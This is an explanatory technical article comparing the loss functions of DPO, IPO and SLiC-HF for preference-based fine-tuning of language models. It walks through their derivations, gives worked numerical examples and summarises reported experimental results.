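# How IPO, SLiC and Nash learning from human feedback differ from DPO in their loss functions

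## What problem do preference losses solve, and how does DPO solve it?

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't particularly incline it to answer questions well, so developers train it further. They usually start with examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then move on to comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons are often easier to collect than good examples, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to write a good one. But a model can't learn from a comparison by imitating it, so developers use a preference loss, a formula that turns "this answer beat that one" into a number that training can reduce.

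*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the DPO loss function. DPO is a shortcut for an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) replace DPO's logistic function with other functions. Nash learning from human feedback goes further by changing what counts as the best model.

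### Policies, pairs and scores

For any prompt x, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response y. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it π(y | x). Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the formulas below drop x and write π(y). The model builds a response out of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. In practice, researchers use natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and log-probability −4.6. A full paragraph can easily have a log-probability below −100. The useful quantity is how far the log-probability has moved from a baseline, because its absolute value means little.

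The baseline is the reference policy, π_ref, a frozen model that usually comes from supervised fine-tuning. The policy being trained normally starts as a copy of it.

A preference pair (y_w, y_l) consists of two responses to one prompt, the first preferred over the second. Both responses come from a data distribution μ. In the simplest case, μ is the reference policy π_ref, meaning that the developer samples two responses from π_ref and asks a rater to choose between them. In most public datasets, however, other models wrote the responses. When the model behind a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses alone, so that π_ref at least resembles the source of the pairs. Offline training uses a fixed set of pairs, while online training keeps sampling new pairs from the model as it changes and collects new judgements on them.

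Raters disagree, so a pair records one draw from something less definite. The preference probability p(y ≻ y') is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y'. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties these probabilities together by assuming that each response has a single score r(y) and that

p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes no probability. DPO's derivation depends on this property.

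Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, because the score gaps add up. A real population of raters might well prefer A to C only 75% of the time without being incoherent. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the exact condition in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. Bradley–Terry scores exist only if, for any three responses, the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. Cyclic preferences break this condition, but preferences with a consistent order can break it too, and a larger model does not help.

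### The RLHF objective and its optimum

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe in three steps: fine-tune a model to follow instructions, train a reward model on preference data, and optimise the policy against that reward model. The reward model scores one response at a time. Its training minimises the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the pairs. This finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under Bradley–Terry.

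The last step then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses drawn from π. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], again over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. If the reference policy gives two responses 50% each and the trained one gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.8·log 1.6 + 0.2·log 0.4, or about 0.19. The regularisation strength β sets the price of each unit. The penalty has a practical purpose: the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and without a brake the policy can drift off to responses whose high scores mean nothing, or collapse onto a single one.

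This objective has an exact solution. Write it as a sum over responses of π(y)·{r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]}, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average under π of

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − r(y)/β.

Now define a new distribution that absorbs the reward into the reference policy:

π_r(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

The constant Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. The quantity to minimise then equals KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z. Since log Z does not depend on π, minimising this quantity means minimising the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. So π_r is the unique best policy.

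The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the better one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward.

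Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible string of text. RLHF avoids computing it by using a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the reward model and shifts the policy towards the higher-scoring ones. This works, but it requires several models, a lot of sampling and careful tuning.

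### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the closed form backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a known reward, they asked which reward would make a known policy best. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log[π_r(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

The unknown Z is still there, but it is the same for every response to the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the gap between two rewards. Subtract the reward of y_l from that of y_w and Z disappears:

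r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β h, where h = log[π_r(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_r(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

The quantity h is the margin. It measures how much more the policy has raised the preferred response than the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. The last step is to put βh where the reward model's loss had the reward gap, and to let π, the policy in training, take the place of π_r. The DPO loss for one pair is

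−log σ(βh).

DPO still trains a reward model, but one with the form β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that if π_ref gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written in this form, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry probabilities. The policy that best fits the preference pairs is therefore already optimal for its implicit reward, so no reinforcement learning is needed.

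The gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters shows what a training step does:

−β·σ(−βh)·[∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)].

Training moves against the gradient, so each step pushes the log-probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. A loss whose gradient passes through both responses in this way is contrastive. The factor σ(−βh) weights the gradient by the probability that the implicit reward assigns to the wrong order. This weight is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy and h = 0. It approaches 1 when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response far above the preferred one, and falls towards 0 as the margin in favour of the preferred response grows.

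The reference policy enters the gradient only through this weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried an objective that raises log π(y_w) and lowers log π(y_l) without the weight, and on a summarisation task the resulting model produced strings of one word repeated dozens of times.

If raters disagree, the same two responses appear in both orders, and the opposing pushes on the margin h balance at a finite value, where βh equals the log-odds of the preference. For a 73% preference, βh = 1, so h = 10 at β = 0.1. If raters are unanimous, the margin can grow without limit, the weakness that led to IPO.

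### One pair in numbers

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities, two from each model. Suppose that, part of the way through training, they are these:

| Response | log π | log π_ref | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, y_w | −42 | −44 | +2 |
| Rejected, y_l | −41 | −38 | −3 |

The margin h is 2 − (−3) = 5. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, which gives βh = 0.5. The implicit reward then gives the recorded choice a probability of σ(0.5) = 0.62. The loss is −log 0.62 = 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.38. For summarisation they used β = 0.5. With the same margin, βh is 2.5 and the loss and weight are both 0.08, so the loss on this pair is already close to its minimum of zero.

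In the table, the policy still gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one (−41 against −42), even though the margin is positive. This is possible because the margin measures the change from the reference policy, which favoured the rejected response by a factor of e^6, about 400. Training has cut that factor to e, about 2.7. The preferred response doesn't have to gain probability either. If training had lowered both log-probabilities, to −46 for the preferred response and −45 for the rejected one, the differences from the reference would have been −2 and −7, giving the same margin of 5 and the same loss. Lambert describes this as a common pattern in DPO training, where both responses lose probability and the rejected one loses more.

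### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

DPO's equivalence with RLHF does not require preferences to follow Bradley–Terry, although the derivation assumed that they do. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever the reward model's loss has a minimiser, that is, whenever some finite set of rewards fits the preferences best. For any reward function r, the Bradley–Terry loss of r equals the DPO loss of π_r, and every policy that DPO could choose is π_r for some r, so minimising one loss also minimises the other. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, extended the result to other functions of the margin, provided that the reward model is trained with the same function.

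If the raters' preferences are cyclic (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), DPO and RLHF will both fit the same distorted summary of what the raters want. The proof that the two methods are equivalent also assumes a policy that can represent any distribution over responses, whereas a real network has a limited number of parameters and cannot change the probability of one response without affecting others.

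*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a toy example in which DPO lowers the average reward below that of the reference policy, even with unlimited data from a true Bradley–Terry population. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable parameter, which raises the probability of the first response as it lowers that of the second. Nearly all the pairs compare the first response with the third. DPO fits those pairs by raising the probability of the first response, which takes probability away from the second, the best of the three. RLHF averages the reward over the policy's own responses, so it would have moved the parameter in the opposite direction.

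*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on which model is limited. RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express the optimum. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the reward model is the limited one. The paper also constructs a task with finite data on which DPO needs many more samples than RLHF, because a separate reward model can exploit the fact that only a few features matter.

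Coverage also matters, because no loss on the margin can determine the probability of a response that never appears in the pairs. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which raters compare only two. The data determine only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, so infinitely many policies fit equally well.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add the further condition that the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. They correctly note that this condition can fail. At the optimum, the log-ratio of the preferred to the rejected response equals the reference policy's log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by β. For the pair in the table, the reference log-ratio is −6, so at β = 0.1 the preferred response becomes more likely only if the reward gap exceeds 0.6, which corresponds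 to about 65% of raters preferring y_w. Below that, RLHF leaves the rejected response more likely, just as DPO does. Yang and colleagues find a difference between the methods because their analysis labels each pair in only one direction, which leaves DPO without a finite optimum. If the labels vary as the raters do, the result of Azar and colleagues applies and the two methods have the same optimum.

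Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Lambert, in a 2026 edition, reports that later controlled comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, but that developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler to run.

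### Where the other methods depart from DPO

The first choice in designing a preference loss is which function to apply to the margin. Tang and colleagues point out that predicting which response was preferred is binary classification, for which statisticians have long had several losses. DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO a squared loss, and the later form of SLiC a hinge loss. They differ mainly in how they treat pairs that are already in the right order.

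The source of the preference pairs is a separate choice from the loss function. Any of these losses can be used offline, on responses that other models generated earlier, or online, on responses that the policy has just generated. Changing the source changes which responses the loss acts on, even if the formula stays the same.

The remaining choice is what each response is compared against. DPO and RLHF give each response its own score, and then it no longer matters what the response was compared with. That makes sense if responses have a single ranking. If they do not, how good a response is depends on what it is compared with, and the designer has to specify this. IPO compares a response with draws from the fixed distribution μ, while Nash learning compares it with responses from a policy that is still being trained.

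## Why does IPO replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss?

When all the recorded votes on a pair agree, no finite margin minimises the DPO loss. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their criticism of DPO on this weakness and proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as a remedy in October 2023. They changed the objective behind DPO, and the squared loss followed from that change.

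### One objective behind RLHF, DPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues started from the RLHF objective and put a function of the preference probability where the reward was. Let Ψ (the Greek letter psi) be any function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never decreases. Their ΨPO objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response from the policy π and y' is a response from the data distribution μ. The policy's responses meet random opponents from μ, and Ψ determines how much each chance of winning is worth. The regularisation strength τ does the job that β does in RLHF.

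The objective has the same shape as RLHF's, so the same algebra solves it. The best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(g(y)/τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and g(y) is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over opponents y' from μ.

Let Ψ be the logit, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)], which turns a probability into log-odds. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y' are r(y) − r(y'). Averaging this over responses y' drawn from μ gives r(y) minus the mean reward under μ. That mean is the same for every y, so it cancels when the policy's probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The optimal policy is therefore the same as for RLHF and DPO.

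In these terms, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of winning, which is a strange measure of success. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about one unit, as does raising it from 99% to 99.6%, but few developers would value the two improvements equally. Log-odds also have no upper limit, which causes the problem with unanimous votes.

IPO takes Ψ to be the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. Then g(y) is the win rate p(y ≻ μ), and the objective is the policy's average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a game in which the learner chooses the best reply to an opponent with a fixed strategy μ.

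Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so those of two responses can differ by at most 1. The formula for π* then limits the margin between the responses to 1/τ, so a larger τ always means a tighter limit. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) contrasts DPO's implicit reward, which is unbounded and can outweigh the KL term, with IPO's bounded preferences.

### What goes wrong when the votes agree

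Suppose that all raters prefer y₁ to y₂, so p(y₁ ≻ y₂) = 1. The logistic function only reaches 1 at infinity, so Bradley–Terry requires an infinite reward gap. The optimal policy then gives y₂ a probability of zero for any finite τ, so the KL penalty has no effect on this pair.

The KL penalty weakens well before preferences become unanimous. A 99% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 99.99% preference to a gap of 9.2, so at the same regularisation strength, an increase of about one percentage point doubles the margin.

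Small samples of raters are often unanimous, even though raters as a whole may rarely be. Suppose 80% of raters prefer y₁. Three raters will all choose y₁ about 51% of the time, and five will about 33% of the time. With a single rater, the observed preference is always 0 or 1. One time in five, that rater chooses the response that most raters like less, and DPO's optimum for that pair then gives the better response zero probability. Azar and colleagues expect this to matter most for language models, where the number of possible prompts and responses is enormous and there is little data on any one of them.

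*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2024) extends the argument to a whole dataset. If no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, every pair's margin tends to infinity as the DPO loss approaches zero, for any positive β. The loss on one pair falls to 0.01 when the margin reaches 4.6 at β = 1 or 46 at β = 0.1, but minimizing the loss pushes the margin higher still in both cases. So β changes how quickly the policy approaches the degenerate solution, but not the solution itself.

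In this setting, the DPO loss reaches its minimum when every rejected response has zero probability and every preferred response has a nonzero probability, however small. A policy can therefore minimise the loss while almost always producing text that isn't in the data.

The assumption of one parameter per response is unrealistic, since a real network shares its parameters across all prompts and responses, so votes on similar pairs can partly average out. Fisch and colleagues reply that the assumption is closer to practice than it looks, because most datasets have only one or a few votes per pair and the models have far more parameters than there are pairs.

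### From win rates to a squared loss

A developer could optimise the IPO objective by reinforcement learning, with the win rate p(y ≻ μ) as the reward, but this would bring back the separate reward model and the sampling during training that DPO avoids. Azar and colleagues instead looked for a loss that works directly on preference pairs.

Let h(y, y') be the margin of y over y' for any two responses, whether or not a rater has compared them. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* at both responses and subtracting gives

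h(y, y') = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ.

The optimal policy satisfies this equation for every two responses. Azar and colleagues call these root-finding problems, because the task is to find a policy for which the two sides differ by zero. One way to solve them all together is to square the differences and minimise their average:

L(π) = E[(h(y, y') − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ)²], with y and y' drawn from μ.

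L is zero at π*. Azar and colleagues prove that it has no other minimum, local or global, provided that μ and π_ref cover the same responses and the policy can represent any distribution over them. In the proof, they give each response a score and obtain the policy by exponentiating and normalising the scores. L is a quadratic function of these scores and curves upwards in every direction except that of adding the same number to every score, which leaves the policy unchanged.

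This loss still contains win rates, which nobody observes. A dataset contains votes. Let I(y, y') be 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y'. Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with this single vote:

E[(h(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ)²].

Azar and colleagues prove in their Proposition 3 that replacing the difference in win rates with the vote changes the loss only by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, so both losses have the same gradient and are minimized by the same policy. This holds even though the two quantities differ on individual pairs. The average vote on a pair is p(y ≻ y'), which depends only on those two responses, while their win rates depend on everything in μ. For two equally good responses, for example, the vote averages one half, but the difference in win rates is 0.

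To see why, expand the squares. Both losses contain the average of h², and the squared targets don't involve the policy, so only the products of h with the targets matter. Write u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'). With votes as the target, the product is u(y)·I − u(y')·I. Averaging the first term over opponents gives u(y)·p(y ≻ μ). In the second term, I = 1 means that y' lost, so the average is u(y')·[1 − p(y' ≻ μ)]. Since y and y' come from the same distribution, the two terms combine into

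E[u(y)·(2p(y ≻ μ) − 1)].

The product has the same average when the target is the difference in win rates, because y and y' are independent and the average win rate of μ against itself is one half. The vote on a single pair is a poor estimate of a difference in win rates, but each response is compared with many others, and its votes across all of them average to its win rate. For two equally good responses, the errors cancel because each response is as likely to come first in the pair as second.

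The proof requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from the same distribution, an assumption that Chen and colleagues also state. Some datasets violate this, for example by pairing the best of several samples with the worst. Minimising the loss on such data may not give the policy that maximises the IPO objective.

One simplification remains. Each recorded vote supplies two terms: the pair in the order (y_w, y_l) with I = 1, and the same pair in the order (y_l, y_w) with I = 0. Using both reduces the variance of the estimate, and their average is

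½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss for one pair:

(h − 1/(2τ))².

Azar and colleagues multiply the squared loss by τ in the version they published in 2024, but not in their 2023 preprint. This factor does not move the minimum, but it scales the gradient, so a learning rate tuned for one form may not suit the other.

The squared loss fits the new objective because a win rate is a mean of votes, and the mean minimises the average squared error. The logistic loss is minimised at the log-odds of the votes instead. Single votes can replace probabilities only if the average of Ψ over the votes equals Ψ of their average. For votes of 0 and 1, this requires Ψ to be a straight line, which rules out other bounded choices that would also have restrained the policy.

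In the final loss, every pair has the same target, 1/(2τ), which is 5 at τ = 0.1 and 1 at τ = 0.5. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, this is a target for the change from the reference policy. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, the trained policy still favours it when the IPO loss is zero. For example, the pair in the earlier table has a margin of 5, so its IPO loss is zero at τ = 0.1, although the policy still favours the rejected response.

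### Worked examples with two and three responses

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with just two responses, y₁ and y₂, and raters who always choose y₁. Both μ and the reference policy give each response a probability of one half. An opponent drawn from μ is y₁ itself half the time, which counts as an even contest, and y₂ the other half. So y₁ has a win rate of ½·½ + ½·1 = ¾, and y₂ has a win rate of ¼. The difference is one half, and the formula for the optimal policy gives

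π(y₁) = σ(1/(2τ)).

When one of two responses is always preferred, IPO's optimal policy gives it a probability of 99.3% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 52.5% at τ = 5, which is close to the reference policy's 50%. DPO's optimal policy gives it 100% at every value of τ.

In the same example, a misleading sample shifts DPO's optimum more than IPO's. If 80% of raters prefer y₁ but the recorded votes happen to be unanimous for it, the optimal probability of y₁ rises from 57% to 62% under IPO with τ = 1, and from 80% to 100% under DPO with β = 1.

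Azar and colleagues then trained small policies on recorded votes. They used a bandit problem, which has a set of options but no prompts, with three responses, y_a, y_b and y_c. The dataset contained three comparisons, in which y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c and y_a beat y_c. The policy consisted of three adjustable scores. For each method and each value of τ, they ran 18,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01 and nine pairs per step drawn at random from these comparisons. They repeated every run with 10 random seeds, and the results varied very little.

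DPO put all the probability on y_a at every value of τ, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as τ increased. All three pairs have the target margin 1/(2τ), but they cannot all reach it, because the margin of y_a over y_c must equal the sum of the other two. IPO should therefore settle where the sum of squared errors is smallest, with margins of 1/(3τ) for y_a over y_b and for y_b over y_c, and 2/(3τ) for y_a over y_c. With a uniform reference policy, the probabilities of y_a, y_b and y_c are then 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

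These compromises are exactly the differences in win rates that the original objective requires. Against a uniform μ, the three responses win 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 of the time, so adjacent win rates differ by one third. Two of the pairs fall short of the common target and the third overshoots it, but together they give the right policy, consistent with Proposition 3.

Azar and colleagues also argue that DPO gives a probability of zero to any response that never wins. They consider this the more common problem in real data, where many responses appear only once. The argument holds for a response that appears only as the loser. Their experiment on this problem is harder to interpret. The dataset printed in both versions of the paper never compares the third response with anything, so neither loss would have a gradient with respect to that response's score.

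### How much of the problem survives in practice

Ordinary RLHF has the same infinite optimum in theory but rarely gets near it. Azar and colleagues observe that a reward model trained on votes of 0 and 1 should learn infinite rewards, but in practice it underfits and learns finite ones. Developers often regularise it too. The KL penalty can balance these finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), which adapts IPO to online training, gives this as one of the two reasons for proposing IPO. The other is that the best policy for DPO's implicit reward may not be a sensible one for the preference probabilities themselves.

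This suggests a different repair, which is to keep a reward model and still avoid reinforcement learning. Fisch and colleagues train a reward model first and then fit the policy with the loss

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − βh(y₁, y₂))².

Any reward model with finite outputs gives every pair of responses a finite target margin. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response always has a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of 0. Its target margin is therefore the same whether the preferred response is slightly better or far better, while a reward model can give a larger target when the difference is clearer.

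Stopping training early can also keep DPO from reaching the degenerate solution. The bandit runs made nine draws per step from only three pairs, so each pair came up about 54,000 times, whereas developers usually pass over a language model's preference data only a few times. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping curbs overfitting, and *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) describes IPO's advantage as being able to train to convergence without it. The experiment shows where DPO ends up if training continues indefinitely, but it doesn't establish that a typical training run gets there.

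Early stopping still can't suit every preference pair. Fisch and colleagues analysed DPO in a simplified language model that ignores word order. The probability of the preferred response fell during training, and it fell faster when the two responses were similar. Stopping early enough to protect the similar pairs will leave the policy undertrained on pairs whose responses are clearly different.

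Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) argue in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that IPO, like DPO, doesn't properly enforce the KL penalty. Its loss controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in each pair. A language model can always produce responses that appear in none of the pairs, and the loss doesn't keep their probabilities near the reference policy's.

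A drawback of the bounded objective is that IPO's optimum depends on μ even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. For two responses with scores of 2 and 1, RLHF and DPO at β = 0.1 give a margin of 10, whatever else μ contains. If nearly all the responses in μ are poor, with a score of −3, the two responses win 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, and IPO at τ = 0.1 gives them a margin of only 0.11. If nearly all the responses in μ have a score of 1.5, the win rates are 62% and 38%, and the margin is 2.4. Chen and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry preferences IPO always raises better responses by more than worse ones, relative to the reference policy, but μ affects the size of the differences. So if a developer collects pairs from a weak model, IPO will do little to separate a good response from a very good one.

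Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four abstract responses and left language models to future work. They showed that the DPO loss has a degenerate optimum and the IPO loss does not, but not that IPO trains a better assistant. Fisch and colleagues later compared both losses with their own method on Google's Palm-2-XS language model, using summaries of Reddit posts. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary was preferred between 20% and 80% of the time. Their method performed about as well as DPO and IPO on data without a length bias, and significantly better than both on biased data. IPO's limit on the margin restrains how far the policy follows the votes, but it cannot correct votes that consistently favour the wrong feature.

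## What does SLiC optimise, and why do two different losses carry its name?

Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which, like IPO's squared loss, stops pushing a pair apart once the margin reaches a finite value. Researchers introduced SLiC in 2022, before DPO existed, to repair models that rank their own outputs badly, a different problem from the one Azar and colleagues addressed. Most comparisons now use the name SLiC for a formula from a later paper. A pair that needs no more training under one of these two losses may still need it under the other.

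### Ranking a model's own samples

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to make one target text per prompt likely, without comparing plausible outputs with each other. In *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) pointed to a symptom of this in beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one. Past a certain point, a wider search finds texts that are more probable but lower in quality.

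Their remedy adds a training stage after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model generates several candidates for each training prompt. A similarity function then compares each candidate with the reference text (the target from the fine-tuning data) by matching the model's internal representations of short spans of tokens. Of any two candidates, the one closer to the reference becomes y_w and the other y_l, and training pushes the log-probability of y_w above that of y_l. This stage uses no human judgements.

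Zhao and colleagues compared four losses for this stage on four summarisation datasets, using a model of about 500 million parameters. They measured quality by ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with the reference text. A plain hinge on the difference in log-probability raised the average score by 4.3% over the fine-tuned model. A hinge whose margin grew with the difference in similarity raised it by 3.6%, and two losses over whole lists of candidates raised it by about 3.5% each. They concluded that the order of the candidates matters more than how far apart they are in quality.

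They also tried keeping the model near its fine-tuned state with either the ordinary fine-tuning loss (cross-entropy) on the reference text or a KL penalty on each token of that text. Each method gave a gain of about 4.1%, compared with 3.5% without regularisation, so about 85% of the improvement remained without either.

### The SLiC-HF loss

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity to a reference text with human preference. Their paper appeared in May 2023, shortly before DPO. The loss for one pair is

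max(0, δ − log π(y_w) + log π(y_l)) − λ log π(y_ref).

The first term, the hinge, is zero when the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability at least δ above that of the rejected one, and it grows linearly as the gap falls below δ. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1, so the hinge reaches zero when the preferred response is about 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. While the gap is smaller than δ, the hinge's gradient pushes log π(y_w) up and log π(y_l) down with the same strength however badly the policy ranks the pair. Once the gap reaches δ, the gradient is zero. The reference policy π_ref does not appear in the loss.

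The second term is the cross-entropy on a target text y_ref, weighted by λ. Despite its subscript, y_ref need not come from π_ref. Zhao and colleagues tried both the human-written summary from the fine-tuning data and the best of the model's own samples as targets. The term rewards the policy for keeping the target likely, which limits how far it moves from the fine-tuned model because fine-tuning had already made such texts likely. It uses only the policy's own probabilities, so training does not need a second copy of the weights in memory.

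The cross-entropy term is closely related to the KL penalty of RLHF. If the targets were random samples from π_ref, the average of −log π(y_ref) would equal KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. RLHF penalises the reverse, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which can have a very different value. If a policy moves 10% of its probability, taken proportionally from all other texts, to a text that π_ref would never produce, the RLHF penalty becomes infinite, while the cross-entropy rises by only −log 0.9, or about 0.1. Cross-entropy is therefore much better at keeping good texts probable than at preventing strange new ones. The actual targets are human-written texts or the best of several samples, so the term corresponds to KL(π_ref ‖ π) only approximately.

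### Two sources of pairs

The simpler recipe, SLiC-HF-direct, applies the loss to existing human comparisons. It needs no reward model and no sampling, and Zhao and colleagues say it is about as complex to engineer as fine-tuning. Its weakness is that other models may have written the responses, so the policy can end up being trained on texts it would rarely produce.

SLiC-HF-sample-rank uses the human comparisons to train a judge instead. The fine-tuned model generates eight responses to each prompt, the judge sorts them into winners and losers, and the loss acts on the resulting pairs. Zhao and colleagues built two judges, a reward model and a ranking model, from Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model. The ranking model compared two summaries and picked the better one. It matched human choices on 73.2% of held-out pairs, compared with 71.3% for the reward model.

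The ranking model compares the candidates in a knockout tournament. Eight candidates need seven comparisons, and each comparison gives one training pair, so every candidate except the winner is the rejected response exactly once. The samples all come from the frozen fine-tuned model, so a developer can generate and rank them in parallel before training starts, whereas PPO has to sample again after every update. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, during training, PPO needs about four times as much memory for model weights as SLiC, because it holds a policy, a value model, a reward model and the original fine-tuned model.

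### Results on Reddit summaries

The main experiments used the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and their short summaries, with 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI researchers had collected on other models' outputs. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The 11-billion-parameter ranking model was the automatic judge, comparing each policy's summaries with the human-written references.

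| Training | Average words | Ranker win rate against reference texts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More fine-tuning on preferred summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More fine-tuning on the ranker's best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF-direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF-sample-rank, ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

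Contrasting good summaries with worse ones helped much more than imitating the good ones. All three SLiC-HF rows use human-written summaries as the cross-entropy target. Replacing these with the best sample changed the ranking-model result only slightly, to 85.51%, so the method works without human-written texts at this stage.

The ranking model that scored the summaries also labelled the training pairs for the run in the last row, so part of that run's lead over SLiC-HF-direct may reflect the ranking model's biases. Human evaluation was a fairer test, although it covered only 100 posts. Raters saw four summaries of each post and chose the sample-rank model's 73% of the time, the reference text 13%, and the supervised model's and the further fine-tuned model's 5% each.

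Zhao and colleagues then compared their summaries with those of OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. In 66% of comparisons, raters preferred the SLiC-HF model that had learned from the ranking model, a statistically significant result. The version that had learned from the reward model won 56% of the time, which was not significant. However, the SLiC-HF summaries in the first comparison were longer, averaging 36.9 words against 33.0 for PPO. Among summaries of similar length, the two methods did about equally well. The 66% is therefore weak evidence that SLiC-HF writes better summaries than PPO, but better evidence that a simpler method with a much smaller policy can match PPO, although the two projects also started from different pretrained models.

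Length was a bigger problem in the direct recipe. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without stabilising. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint selected with the ranking model before the summaries had grown too long. The sample-rank recipe converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the direct recipe has this problem because other models wrote its pairs.

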